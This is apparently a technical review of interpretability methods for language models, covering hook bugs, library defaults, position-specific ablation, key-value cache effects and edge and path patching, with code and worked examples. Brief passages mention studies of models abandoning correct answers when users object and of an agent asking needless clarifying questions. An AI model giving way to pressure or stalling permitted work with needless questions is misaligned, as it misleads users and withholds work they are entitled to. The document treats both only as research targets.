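If `remove_head` runs after `save` in the same forward pass, it also zeroes the head in the cache. A researcher who later patches in the "clean" activation will be patching in zeros, and may conclude that the head's output cannot repair the behaviour. Saving `inputs[0].detach().clone()` prevents this. Senthil Kumar detaches each activation and moves it to the CPU, which makes a copy if the model is on a GPU. If the model is already on the CPU, PyTorch returns the same tensor, so `remove_head` can still zero the cached head.

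Editing a module's input inside a forward hook is also unreliable. The module has already used the input by then, so the edit cannot affect its output, as an older version of the PyTorch documentation warns. An in-place edit can still affect the rest of the model. In GPT-2, the input to a block's first normalization is the residual stream, and the block later adds the attention output to that same tensor. Editing it in place would therefore change the residual stream without changing that block's attention output.

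### What the libraries change by default

TransformerLens used to load models into its own implementation, `HookedTransformer`, and change their weights by default to make them easier to analyse. In version 3.0, released on April 17, 2026, the new `TransformerBridge` instead wraps the original Hugging Face model and keeps its weights as they are (Larson, 2026, *TransformerLens 3.0*). Calling `enable_compatibility_mode()` restores the old processing, which TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Compatibility Mode* describes step by step.

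One step subtracts the mean from what each component writes to the residual stream. If the model's normalization already subtracts the mean, this changes the activations but not the predictions. For example, a vector (3, 1, 2) becomes (1, −1, 0). Another step shifts all the logits at a position by the same amount. This changes the raw logits but not the probabilities or logit differences, so a comparison with the original model should use log-probabilities.

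A third step affects zero ablation. It moves the bias in the value vectors into the output projection's bias. Write $u_j$ for the value at position $j$ before the model adds the head's bias $b_V^h$. Because the attention weights sum to one, head $h$ writes

$$\sum_j a_{ij}\,(u_j + b_V^h)\,W_O^h \;=\; \sum_j a_{ij}\,u_j\,W_O^h \;+\; b_V^h W_O^h .$$

With the original weights, zeroing the head's output removes both terms. After the processing, the second term is part of $b_O$ and stays in the model. The same code can therefore give a different effect for the same GPT-2 head depending on how the researcher loaded the model. Mean ablation gives the same result either way, because the head's mean output includes any part of the bias that remains in the head.

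Hook names can mislead as well:

- TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Model Structure* lists `attn.hook_out` under two older names. One meant the output of the attention layer, and the other meant the whole residual stream after attention. Zeroing the stream would do far more damage.
- The same page gives attention scores a batch axis but lists attention patterns without one. With a batch axis, `pattern[:, 3]` selects head 3. Without it, the same code selects the fourth query position in every head.
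- In OLMo 2 and similar models, some of the older names refer to a different point in the block.
- TransformerLens adds a beginning-of-sequence token by default, even for models trained without one, according to TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.model_bridge.bridge module*. If a researcher counted positions without that token, the hook will act one token too early.

Two other libraries, nnsight and pyvene, can intervene on supported PyTorch models. *MURANO* (Makou, Böge and colleagues, 2026) builds on nnsight and adds a common way to address a model's parts. An address can specify a layer, head, token position and projection, such as the head's query. Only one of its operations can target a projection, and the others reject an address that includes one. If they ignored the projection instead, a researcher who asked to change a head's query might change the whole head.

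Hooked software can also behave differently from ordinary software before anyone intervenes. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, studied whether models abandon correct answers when a user objects. Llama-3.1-8B fell into repetitive loops in 13% of conversations in TransformerLens, compared with under 1% when a faster program ran the same weights. Their largest ablation effect, in another model, was 4.8 percentage points, so comparing an ablated run in one program with a baseline from the other could have produced a false effect. They ran the ablated and baseline conversations in TransformerLens, and loops were equally common in both. Still, the finding that ablation had no effect in Llama comes from a model that was not behaving normally.

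### Three models that ignored their input

A model can also be broken before the researcher attaches any hooks. In *The Mask Is Not the Model*, Kim, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models leak information from later tokens to earlier ones. They ran each model on two sequences that differed only in the last token, used hooks to record every layer, and compared the activations at all earlier positions. In a correct model, the difference is exactly zero.

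To check the test, Kim and colleagues added leaks on purpose. Eight kinds of leak at three depths gave 24 trials per model, and in eight public models the test found the right layer every time. Three Falcon-H1 models, with 0.5, 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, also showed a difference of exactly zero at every layer. But when Kim and colleagues added the leaks to these models, the test detected 0 of 24.

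The code that added the faults had run and returned a tensor of the expected kind. Kim and colleagues then checked the last position, where the inputs differed, and found no difference in the logits there either. The embeddings of the two tokens differed by only 3.78e-23. As loaded, the models' outputs did not depend on their input, although the logits varied by position and looked reasonable. Kim and colleagues did not find the cause. During loading, the software had warned that optional fused kernels were missing and that it had skipped some incompatible compiled code.

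Activation patching on these copies would have suggested that no component mattered, because every donor prompt would have supplied the same activations as the original. Kim and colleagues now accept a clean result only if the test also detects the added faults in the same loaded copy of the model. A later table lists a 1.5-billion-parameter Falcon-H1 model as clean on longer sequences, but they could not add the faults to some models in that table, and they treat clean results without this check as provisional.

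The longer sequences were necessary because two other models, Zamba2 and Nemotron-H, process text in chunks of 256 and 128 tokens and leak information only across chunk boundaries. The first tests used only 48 tokens, so they could not have revealed this leak even with working hooks. The faulty code runs only when certain fused kernels are missing, so two researchers with the same model can get different results depending on their installed packages.

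### Five bugs in one study

Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe (2026), in *Human Interventions as Labels*, looked for the part of a model that makes an AI agent ask needless clarifying questions. They list five bugs in their own software:

| Bug | What exposed it | Effect on the results |
|---|---|---|
| A converted copy of OLMo-3 lacked an attention weight, so different prompts gave identical activations | A test that different prompts produce different activations at the last token | Probes and patches would have used meaningless activations |
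| The program did not stop at the end of the agent's turn, so "d1" became "d1user" | Comparing the unedited model with its earlier behaviour | The unedited model looked worse than it was, which made every edit look better |
| The software had processed the weights, but a sparse dictionary expected raw activations | A high reconstruction error, which prompted a review of the code | Never measured |
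| A model stayed on the CPU | An error when loading | None |
| An old model stayed in GPU memory | An out-of-memory error | None |

The OLMo-3 bug resembles the Falcon-H1 failure, and comparing the activations from two prompts would catch both. The check that exposed the end-of-turn bug is less sensitive. After the repair, the unedited models' rates of needless questions still differed from their earlier values by up to 8 percentage points, so the check could have missed a fault with a smaller effect.

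The third bug is the hardest to catch. A sparse dictionary (or sparse autoencoder) is trained to rebuild a model's activations from a small number of learned directions, and it fits only the kind of activations it was trained on. In this study, the reconstruction error was 8.65 before the fix and 8.58 after it. The error measure was faulty because it divided by the variation between prompts, and the study had deliberately used pairs of nearly identical prompts. A different measure, relative error, gave 0.18. The original measure led to the discovery of the bug but could not show whether the fix had worked.

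### Three checks and their tolerances

A researcher can check a hook by patching a layer with its own activations, which means saving the layer's output and writing it back on a second run of the same prompt. Nothing should change, and Khan and colleagues measured a difference of exactly 0.0. A change would suggest misaligned positions, a loss of numerical precision or a cache altered by an in-place edit. This check cannot detect a hook that never runs, because that changes nothing either. It also cannot detect a hook in the wrong place, because writing a slice of the projected output back to itself has no effect.

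**Repeating an intervention with a known effect can reveal a broken hook.** The heads that copy the name in the IOI task in GPT-2 small are a convenient choice. When Makou and colleagues replaced each head's output at the last token with its value from a corrupted prompt, the logit difference fell most for the three heads that Wang and colleagues had identified as the main copiers. Replacing the same three heads' outputs with their means, however, raised it slightly, from 3.484 to 3.520. Someone who used mean replacement as the control and expected a drop would have suspected a broken hook, although the more likely explanation is that other heads compensated. The control should therefore use the same type of intervention as the result it repeats. It should also run on the same loaded model as the experiment, with prompts of the same length.

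When the researcher removes the hook and runs the model again, the output should return to its original value. It will not if they ran a notebook cell twice and attached two copies of the hook, because the variable that held the first copy's handle now holds the second's, so the first copy stays attached. It also will not if something permanently changed the weights, as TransformerLens' compatibility mode does. The only way to undo that change is to reload the model.

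How much difference to tolerate depends on what the researcher compares:

| Comparison | Reported difference |
|---|---|
| Layer patched with its own activations (Khan and colleagues) | 0.0 |
| Earlier positions in two runs that differ only in the last token, four models in 32-bit precision (Kim and colleagues) | 0.0, identical to the last bit |
| Unfused attention and the stock model, 32-bit (Khan and colleagues) | up to 6e-5 in the logits |
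| Processing a text token by token with stored keys and values, or all at once (Kim and colleagues) | up to 1.85e-4 |
| 16-bit and 32-bit precision (Aamir and Bin Adil) | a different verdict in 10 to 12% of conversations |

When the code and precision are the same, as in self-patching or after removing a hook, even a tiny difference in output needs an explanation. Small differences between implementations are normal, but they can add up over a long generated text, where one changed token can alter the text after it.

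Removing a hook does not always undo its effects during generation, because the model stores keys and values from tokens it has already processed. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) uses this to test whether models can report changes to their own activations. In one condition the hook stays on while the model answers the question about its state, and in another it is removed just before the question. Any sign of the intervention in the second condition must have persisted from the earlier text.

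## Ablating one token position, all positions, or only the prompt

Even with a working hook, researchers must choose which tokens it acts on. An attention head has the same weights at every position, but its input differs from token to token, so it can be essential at one token and useless at the others.

### Two ablations of one sentence

GPT-2 splits "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" into 14 tokens. The circuit that Wang and colleagues found uses only a few of them:

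| Token | Heads that act there | Where they attend | What they write |
|---|---|---|---|
| "went" | Previous-token heads | First "John" | The token before this one was "John" |
| Second "John" | Induction heads | "went" | This name has occurred before, and where |
| Second "John" | Duplicate-token heads | First "John" | The same |
| Final "to" | S-inhibition heads | Second "John" | A signal that steers attention away from "John" |
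| Final "to" | Name movers | "Mary" | "Mary" |

Ablating a previous-token head only at the final position removes what it writes at the last "to", which is information about "drink". No head in the circuit uses that information. Ablating the head at all positions also removes what it writes at "went". The induction heads then have trouble finding "went", and the signal that "John" is a repeat weakens. The signal need not disappear, because the duplicate-token heads get the same information from the first "John". The previous-token head can look irrelevant in the first experiment and useful in the second, and both results would be correct.

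The two ablations should differ less for a name mover. Removing its output at the final position already removes the copied name. The all-position hook also removes 13 earlier outputs, but these can reach the final position only through attention in later layers. The main name movers are in layers 9 and 10 of a model with layers 0 to 11, so only one or two layers follow them. For a head in the last layer, the two ablations give exactly the same next-token prediction.

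Ablating a head at the final position measures more than its direct effect on the output, because components in later layers still respond to the change at that token. For example, removing an S-inhibition head there changes which tokens the name mover heads attend to.

Mean ablation at a single position also requires a mean computed at that position. The tenth token may be a name in one sentence template and a verb in another, so Wang and colleagues averaged each head's output only over sentences from the same template.

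Some studies use both scopes. Kadir and colleagues zero heads at every position to screen for those that retrieve an IP address or domain name, because they also want to block information that later layers read from earlier tokens. They then patch the 50 highest-ranked heads at the final position only, and use the patching scores to choose among heads that passed a selectivity test. A head that works like a previous-token head could do well in the screening but score close to zero in the patching. Their final selection therefore favours heads that act at the final position, where the answer appears, and may omit heads that prepare the information at earlier tokens.

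*In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* instead patches each head only at the position where its stage of the proposed circuit occurs. Its two controls use the same positions. Controls covering all positions would have changed more of the model than the patch being tested. One control patches randomly chosen heads from outside the circuit. The other takes activations from a prompt with the same rule but different tokens, to check whether the patch works regardless of the specific tokens.

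### Finding circuits position by position

Researchers can work out the relevant positions by hand for one type of sentence, but automatic circuit searches have to score a very large number of edges (connections between components). Many of these searches add up an edge's scores across positions and then keep the edge everywhere or nowhere. Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, use two toy examples to show what can go wrong:

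| | Edge A | Edge B | Edge C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Example 1:** position 1 | 100 | 1 | −10 |
| position 2 | −100 | 3 | 12 |
| sum | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| **Example 2:** position 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 1 |
| position 2 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| sum | 2 | 3 | 2.5 |

In the first example, edge A has by far the largest effects, but they cancel, so A ranks last. Missing such edges lowers the search's recall, the share of the relevant edges it finds. In the second example, A has the largest effect at any one position, but edges with smaller effects at both positions rank above it. A search that ignores position also keeps each chosen edge at every token, including tokens where the edge does nothing. This lowers precision, the share of the edges in the circuit that are relevant.

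Haklay and colleagues checked how much this matters for the IOI task in GPT-2 small. They ranked the edges once with absolute scores, which cannot cancel, and once with signed scores summed over the positions in each prompt. The two lists of the top 1% of edges differed by 17.1%, while lists made with the same method on different sets of prompts differed by 3.9%. Ranking edges by their largest score at any position, instead of their total, changed the list by 17.5%, against 3.6% for the control. The ranking therefore depends on how one combines positions, but we can't tell from these figures which ranking is right, since nobody has a complete list of the edges that GPT-2 uses for the task.

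Their alternative, position-aware edge attribution patching (PEAP), scores each edge separately at each position. It builds on an existing shortcut that estimates the effect of patching an edge from component $u$ to component $v$ without running the patch:

$$g(e) = (z_u^* - z_u)^\top \nabla_v M$$

Here $z_u$ is the output of $u$ on the original prompt, $z_u^*$ is its output on a contrasting prompt, and $\nabla_v M$ is the gradient of the metric $M$ (such as the logit difference) with respect to the input of $v$. A shortcut is necessary because GPT-2 small has about 590,000 edges on an IOI sentence, counting each position separately, and Llama-3-8B has about 26 million.

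The formula works only when $u$ and $v$ are at the same position. Attention heads move information between positions, so PEAP uses a different calculation for edges that cross positions. It swaps in one value, key or query from the contrasting prompt, recomputes the head's output, and multiplies the resulting change by the gradient at that output.

Prompts of different lengths raise a further problem, because the fifth token may play a different role in each. Haklay and colleagues divide each prompt into labelled spans, using a template they call a schema. In prompts about how long an event lasted, "war" and "Black Plague" both fill the "Subject" span, although they may have different numbers of tokens. The score of an edge between two spans is the sum of the token-level scores between them, averaged over prompts, so effects can still cancel within a span. The spans must also come in the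 same order in every prompt, so IOI sentences that name Mary first need a separate circuit from those that name John first.

Writing schemas by hand takes knowledge of both the task and the model, so Haklay and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write and apply them. The resulting circuits were about as faithful as those from human schemas, as long as Claude also received a list of the tokens that most influenced the model under study. On a task about years, Claude separated the first two digits of the start year from the last two when it had this list, as the human schema did, but put all four in one span when it didn't.

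In the year task, GPT-2 small must complete sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" with a later year. On this task, position-aware circuits were about as faithful as circuits from the older method but had orders of magnitude fewer edges. They also reached high faithfulness at much smaller sizes on the IOI task, in both GPT-2 small and Llama-3-8B, and on a gender-bias task in Llama. Part of this reduction comes from how edges are counted. The older method must include an edge at every token, so in a 14-token sentence that edge counts 14 times. But the faithfulness results show that the model can do these tasks without most of those copies.

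### Audio, transcript and question

Ablating a group of components at only some positions can also show where in a long prompt they act. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Concentrated Causal Influence, Distributed Diagnostic Information*, studied models that accept both speech and text. Each prompt contained a person's description of a picture, as audio, a transcript or both, followed by the question of whether the speaker was cognitively healthy or impaired. They selected 0.5% of a model's MLP neurons that were active more often for one group of speakers than for the other, and set them to zero at chosen positions while the model processed the prompt.

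The table gives the change in the average probability of "impaired" for two sets of neurons. Removing Kimi-Audio's set, which favours "healthy", should raise the probability, while removing MiniCPM's set, which favours "impaired", should lower it.

| Ablated positions | Kimi-Audio | MiniCPM-o-4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| All | +0.267 | −0.253 |
| All but the last | +0.252 | −0.261 |
| Last only | +0.014 | +0.017 |
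| Audio | +0.038 | −0.084 |
| Transcript | +0.016 | −0.034 |
| Rest of the prompt, except the last | +0.227 | −0.161 |

Ablating these neurons at only the last position has little effect, so that test alone would make them seem unimportant. Most of the effect comes from tokens outside the audio and transcript, mainly the question and answer options that follow them. Where the effect occurs depends partly on the prompt format. When Zhao and colleagues labelled the options with numbers instead of letters, ablating the neurons at the tokens after the audio and transcript had less effect, and in MiniCPM the effect fell by about half.

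The position at which an ablation has an effect can also limit what we can infer about the model's use of the evidence. When Zhao and colleagues removed a third set of Kimi-Audio neurons only at the instruction tokens before the recording, the probability of "impaired" rose by 0.042. Tokens cannot attend to later ones, so the neurons' activity there could not depend on anything the speaker said. Some of this set's influence therefore does not come from information about the speaker.

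In a separate test with transcripts alone as input, ablating four sets of neurons at transcript positions gave 11 to 38% of the all-position effect on the log-odds of "impaired". Zhao and colleagues warn that these ratios compare separate interventions and are not additive shares. If two tokens carry the same information and the model can use either, removing it from one may have no effect, while removing it from both has a large effect. If the model needs both tokens, ablating either one could produce the full effect, and the two ratios would add up to 200%. The last four rows of the table cover every position exactly once, yet for Kimi-Audio their effects sum to 0.295, about 10% more than the effect of ablating all positions together.

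These position tests leave out Qwen3-Omni-30B, although its neurons had some of the largest effects in the study. It is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small networks, called experts. Each expert receives only its own tokens, without their positions in the sequence, so the last row of its input may not be the last token of the prompt. Zhao and colleagues' recording code recovers the positions by repeating the routing, but their intervention code does not. They describe this as a limit of the implementation, not the method.

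### Prompt-only and every-step hooks

When a model generates text, the researcher must also decide how long the hook stays active. The model first processes the whole prompt in one pass (prefill) and stores the keys and values from every layer in a key-value cache. Each later step processes one new token, adds its keys and values to the cache, and attends to all cached positions. After a prompt of $M$ tokens and $T$ further steps, the cache covers $M + T$ positions (*Moment-KV*, 2026).

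Suppose a hook removes a head in layer 5 during prefill and then stops. The keys and values in layer 5 and earlier layers stay the same, because the model computes them before the head writes its output. Later layers compute their keys and values from the altered residual stream and store them in the cache. Every generated token then attends to these altered entries, even though the head is working normally again. If the hook stays on during generation, it also removes the head's output at each new token.

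Prompt-only ablation can also affect the generated text by changing the first generated token, because the model then continues from different text. To separate this from the effect of the cache, a researcher can give the ablated and intact models the same continuation and compare their predictions.

The same hook can do different things depending on whether the software uses a cache:

| Hook | With a cache | Without a cache |
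|---|---|---|
| All positions, every step | Changes the prompt and every generated token | The same |
| `[:, -1]`, every step | Changes the last prompt token and every generated token, and the effects stay in the cache | Changes only the newest token; the model recomputes earlier ones without the change |
| All positions, first step only | Changes the prompt, and later tokens read the altered entries | Affects the first prediction directly; the model then recomputes the prompt without the change |

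If a hook on the last position stays attached during generation, it acts on every new token. A hook on the slice `[:, 5:6]` has no effect in a one-token step because the slice is empty.

Patches made for the prompt need particular care. The saved tensor contains one activation for each prompt token, but a generation step has room for only one. If the hook copies as many positions as fit, it gives every generated token the activation of the first prompt token. Senthil Kumar prevents this by checking the length of the input:

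```
def patch(module, inputs, output):
    out = output[0].clone()
    if out.shape[1] == 1:          # one new token: leave it alone
        return output
    n = min(out.shape[1], saved.shape[1])
    out[:, :n] = saved[:, :n]
    return (out,) + output[1:]
```

This check works only if the model uses the cache and generates one token at a time. Some software processes several proposed tokens at once to save time, and the hook would wrongly treat them as a prompt.

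Senthil Kumar used prompt-only patches to study why switching on reasoning makes Qwen3 models follow some instructions better and others worse. Depending on the model, patches from the successful run restored success in 32 to 58% of cases for instructions about exact form, such as avoiding commas, and in 14 to 40% of cases for instructions that need counting or planning. Senthil Kumar suggests that planning depends more on the reasoning the model writes after the prompt, which a prompt-only patch cannot supply.

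This interpretation has a problem. In the prompts that Senthil Kumar prints, the versions with and without reasoning are identical except that the one without reasoning ends with an empty reasoning block. Later tokens cannot affect activations at earlier positions, and the patch covers only the positions that both versions share. Apart from rounding, it should therefore replace each activation with the value it already had.

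The patches do not appear to have a specific effect. Restoration rates for attention and MLP patches differed by at most 1.2 percentage points, and depth made little difference. In cases where at least one patch restored success, an average of more than three quarters of the patches tried did so. The restored answers may therefore come from rounding or some other difference between the original and repeated generations. Senthil Kumar could test this by patching each failing run with its own activations.

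In *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) compared skipping one layer throughout with skipping it only during prefill, mainly in Qwen3-8B-Base on school maths problems. They measured the disturbance to what each later layer added to the residual stream, where 0 means no change and 1 means a change as large as the original addition. In both conditions, skipping middle layers tended to cause the largest disturbances. The prefill-only result shows that what these layers write during prefill continues to affect later steps. It doesn't show how much accuracy depends on those writes, because the disturbance is measured on activations, not answers.

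*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* either leaves the hook on during the question about the model's state or removes it beforehand. It compares the two conditions because an active hook could make the model misread the question. Neither condition produced reports better than chance in the two models compared, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. But the comparison had only 12 usable pairs of trials per condition for Qwen and 10 for Mistral, so it could have detected only a large difference.

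A classifier detected the same kind of intervention from the activations with 95.8% accuracy in Qwen and 75.0% in Mistral. It used activations averaged over the prompt positions, so this does not show that the information reached the tokens where the model forms its answer.

A researcher can also change the key-value cache and leave the current computation alone. *KV-Cache Patching* (2026) swaps the stored keys and values of earlier tokens between a base model and its fine-tuned version, either for the prompt only or for the generated tokens too. Because it replaces a token's entries only after the model has used that token to predict the next one, the method separates what fine-tuning changed in the stored context from what it changed in the processing of the current token. A prefill hook cannot do this, because it alters both the cache and the first prediction.

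Cached entries can also end up in an experiment by accident. *Same Targets, Different Computation* (2026) combines the early layers of a base model with the late layers of its instruction-tuned version, and the reverse. If it had kept the cache from the base model's own run, the instruction-tuned layers would have attended to keys and values computed by the base model's late layers. The study therefore discards the cache and recomputes the prompt and all the text so far for every combination, which takes more computation but ensures that every key and value comes from the model under test.

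## Removing a component everywhere or cutting one connection

When a hypothesis concerns only one of the components that read a head's output, researchers can cut that single connection instead of removing the head. Cutting the connection may have a larger or smaller effect than removing the head, or even the opposite effect.

A model made of three numbers shows why:

$$b = c - 0.5a, \qquad y = a + b$$

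With $a = 2$ and $c = 3$, $b$ is 2 and the output $y$ is 4. The component $a$ affects the output directly and also through $b$, which partly cancels the direct effect.

| Intervention | $b$ | $y$ | Change in $y$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove $a$ everywhere | 3 | 3 | −1 |
| Cut only the connection from $a$ to the output | 2 | 2 | −2 |
| Cut only the connection from $a$ to $b$ | 3 | 5 | +1 |

Removing $a$ everywhere changes the output by −1, which is the total effect through all routes. The direct effect, through the direct route from $a$ to the output alone, is −2. The remaining +1 is the indirect effect through $b$. Someone who measured only the total effect might conclude that $a$ matters little, although it directly supplies half of the output.

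The effects of the two cuts add up to the total effect because this model only adds and scales. Suppose the output were $y = ab$ instead, still starting at 4. Removing $a$ everywhere would change it by −4, cutting $a$ from the output would also change it by −4, and cutting $a$ from $b$ would change it by +2. The effects of the two cuts would then add up to −2, half the total effect, because a change in $b$ makes no difference once $a$ is gone. Transformers multiply activations in many places, such as queries with keys and attention weights with values, so the effects of separate cuts need not add up to the total effect.

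### Three graphs of the same transformer

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) describes three equivalent ways to draw a transformer as a graph. Each allows a more specific intervention than the last.

The residual graph follows the model's code and connects all components through the residual stream. Changing a component's output in this graph is node ablation, and it can affect every later component.

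The factorized graph has a separate edge from each component to every later one. This is possible because the residual stream is a sum, so a component's input is the embedding plus the outputs of all earlier components. Edge ablation changes one of these outputs only in the input to one chosen component.

The tree separates every route from input to output. If two components take input from the same head, the tree contains two copies of that head, each with its own copies of everything before it. Path ablation changes the input to selected routes only.

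Testing individual edges or paths takes far more forward passes than testing whole components. GPT-2 small has 156 heads and MLPs, so testing each of them takes 156 forward passes per prompt. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) count about 32,000 edges in the model in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, with each head's query, key and value inputs counted separately. The number of paths grows exponentially with depth. In each block, a path can go through one of 12 heads or bypass them all, then go through the MLP or bypass it, which gives 13 × 2 = 26 options. Over 12 blocks, this gives $26^{12}$, or about $10^{17}$ paths, without counting token positions.

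Conmy and colleagues automated the search for important edges with an algorithm called ACDC. It starts at the output and works backwards, ablating one edge at a time. If ablating an edge changes the model's output distribution by less than a threshold, the edge stays ablated for the rest of the search. On the task of completing a range of years, ACDC kept 68 edges, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand. On another task, the result depended on the order in which the algorithm tried the edges. This can happen when the effect of one edge depends on which other edges remain.

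A method that takes less compute uses gradients to estimate the effects of all the edges at once. Syed, Rager and Conmy, in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, need only two forward passes and one backward pass for the whole model. Haklay and colleagues later extended this gradient shortcut to token positions. The linear approximation can misjudge edges where the model responds very nonlinearly. *Beyond Patching* (2026) explains that some variants average the gradient over several points between the two prompts, which takes one forward and one backward pass per point.

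Searches that score nodes can't simply replace searches that score edges. Miller and colleagues point out that two components may both be important while the connection between them is not. They recommend testing a circuit with edge ablations if its description specifies edges. Wang and colleagues specified edges in their IOI circuit but tested it by ablating nodes. Miller and colleagues obtained substantially higher scores for the circuit when they ablated edges instead.

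### How to cut an edge with hooks

To ablate an edge, a researcher records what the earlier component writes and then corrects for it at the input of one later component. *How To Do Patching Fast* gives the general rule: add the replacement value minus the current value. For zero ablation, this means subtracting the current value. In GPT-2, the following code cuts the connection from head `h` in block 5 to the MLP in block 8:

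```
s = slice(h*d_head, (h+1)*d_head)

def save_head(module, inputs):
    saved["w"] = inputs[0][..., s] @ module.weight[s]   # what head h writes

def cut_edge(module, inputs):
    return (inputs[0] - saved["w"],)

blocks[5].attn.c_proj.register_forward_pre_hook(save_head)
blocks[8].ln_2.register_forward_pre_hook(cut_edge)
```

The second hook returns a new tensor, so only the normalization before the MLP receives the altered vector. An in-place subtraction would change the residual stream.

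Cutting a connection takes more work when the later component is an attention head. All 12 heads in a block read the same normalized vector, so a similar hook on `ln_1` would cut the connection to all of them. To cut the connection to one head, a researcher can compute the queries, keys and values from the altered vector and copy in only that head's part. This doesn't affect the other heads' queries, keys and values because each head has its own columns in the query, key and value matrices.

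*How To Do Patching Fast* describes the AutoCircuit library, which can patch any set of edges in one forward pass. The library stores every component's output and gives each later component a mask that selects which of those outputs to replace. Replacing a component's output along all its outgoing edges has exactly the same effect as node ablation, so comparing the two results is a useful test of the code. The method relies on the residual stream being a plain sum of component outputs, so it would not work in BERT, which normalizes the stream after each addition.

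### What counts as a direct effect

Whether an effect is direct depends on which components appear in the graph. Wang and colleagues thought that the IOI task mainly required moving information between tokens, so they treated only attention heads as components. To measure the route from one head to a later receiver, they used this procedure:

1. Run the model on the original prompt and on a prompt with other names, and save the output of every head.
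2. Run the original prompt again with the chosen head's output from the other prompt. Hold all other heads at their original outputs, but let the MLPs and normalization recompute. Save what the receiver computes from these inputs.
3. Run the original prompt once more, replacing only the receiver's activation with the saved one.

If the receiver is the final state of the residual stream, the intervention measures the head's direct effect on the logits, including any influence that passes through MLPs on the way. In a graph that treats MLPs as separate components, that influence would be indirect. Two studies can therefore report different "direct effects" for the same head and both be correct.

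Wang and colleagues' path patching tests one connection between heads at a time, but later work uses the term for a more general method.

### Global and local edits in GPT-2 small

Franco and Crovella (2024) made an early direct comparison between changing what a head writes and changing what one later head reads in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*. They ran 256 IOI prompts through GPT-2 small and traced which heads influenced where later heads attended. Each head compares tokens along up to 64 pairs of directions, but a few pairs usually accounted for the attention score. They used the term "signal" for the part of an earlier head's output that lies along those directions.

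A global intervention subtracts the signal from the earlier head's output, so the change can affect every later component. A local intervention subtracts it only from the later head's input, after normalization. Franco and Crovella also added the signal instead of subtracting it. As controls, they repeated the edits with an equal number of directions chosen at random from those the later head was not using. These controls match the number of directions but not necessarily the size of the change.

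Subtracting a signal usually lowered the logit difference, and adding a signal usually raised it. Either the local or the global intervention could have the larger effect. Where the local effect was larger, Franco and Crovella suggest that other components had modified the signal after the global edit, much as $b$ offsets the loss of $a$ in the example above. Where the global effect was larger, several heads had probably been using the same signal, so when it was removed from one head's input, the others could still use it. In the example, the global effect is larger if $b = c + 0.5a$. Removing $a$ everywhere then changes the output by −3, while cutting only its direct route changes it by −2.

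For one name mover, L9H6, the two interventions had opposite effects on the logit difference. Removing signals from the earlier heads' outputs lowered it, while removing them only at the input of L9H6 raised it, even though L9H6's attention scores fell as intended. A researcher could conclude from the global result that the signals help the model and from the local result that they harm it through L9H6. Both can be true, just as removing $a$ everywhere lowers $y$ by 1 while cutting it from $b$ raises $y$ by 1.

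Franco and Crovella also ablated several edges together. The effects were often additive when the edges lay on parallel routes, but generally not when one edge fed into another. All of these edits were small, typically changing the length of the edited vector by less than 1%, so the sizes of the effects are little help in predicting what removing a whole head would do.

### Path patching

Cutting an edge alters everything that passes along it, but a hypothesis may concern only some of the routes through that edge. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method to any set of complete paths from input to output. They illustrate it with a network of two layers, $f_0$ and $f_1$, each of which adds its output to the stream. Written out in full, with a separate label for each use of the input, the network is

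$$y = f_1(f_0(x_3) + x_2) + f_0(x_1) + x_0 .$$

There are four paths, one for each copy of $x$. Suppose the hypothesis is that $f_1$ does not use the output of $f_0$. Only $x_3$ passes through $f_0$ and then $f_1$, so the researcher sets $x_3$ to a different input and keeps the other three. If the output changes, the hypothesis is wrong.

Edge ablation can often give the same result with less computation, but only if no component has to produce two different outputs in the same run. *How To Do Patching Fast* gives a case where edge ablation fails. In it, heads A and B both feed an MLP, and heads C and D both read the MLP's output. Patching the routes from A to C and from B to D, but not those from A to D or B to C, would require the MLP to send different outputs to C and D.

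Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues score a hypothesis by replacing the input to every path it calls unimportant and measuring how far the output moves. They call the average change the unexplained effect. The proportion explained is

$$1 - \frac{\text{unexplained effect of the hypothesis}}{\text{unexplained effect if no path is important}} .$$

One test of the standard account of induction heads used a two-layer model without MLPs. In that account, the induction head's keys depend only on the previous-token head, and its queries and values come directly from the tokens. The score is 0% if the hypothesis does no better than treating the two induction heads as irrelevant, and 100% if the loss is unchanged on every token.

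| Paths assumed to be important | Proportion explained |
|---|---|
| The standard account | 28.2% |
| Also paths from the same tokens through other first-layer heads | 48.6% |
| Also up to three recent tokens for the queries and keys | 55.2% |
| Also paths that let one head copy repeated words regardless of context | 73.5% |

Ablating whole heads could have shown that the induction heads matter, but not that the standard account explains less than a third of their effect. One of the heads also raised the probability of words that had already appeared, whether or not the preceding words matched.

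All the unimportant paths receive the same replacement input. Suppose $f_0(x)$ is close to $-x$, so that the last two terms of the network nearly cancel. Replacing the inputs to both paths with the same value then changes the output very little, even though replacing either input alone changes it a lot. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues count such a pair as unimportant on the inputs they tested, but the paths may not cancel on other inputs.

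A high score shows that the chosen paths are sufficient, but other paths may do the same job. If a model's output is the majority vote of identical components, any majority of them scores 100%. In a separate test, GPT-2 small completed prompts such as "The organization estimates that 40-" with a second number. Keeping 8 of the 144 heads explained 98.0% of the effect, but some of the other 136 may still contribute when the model runs normally.

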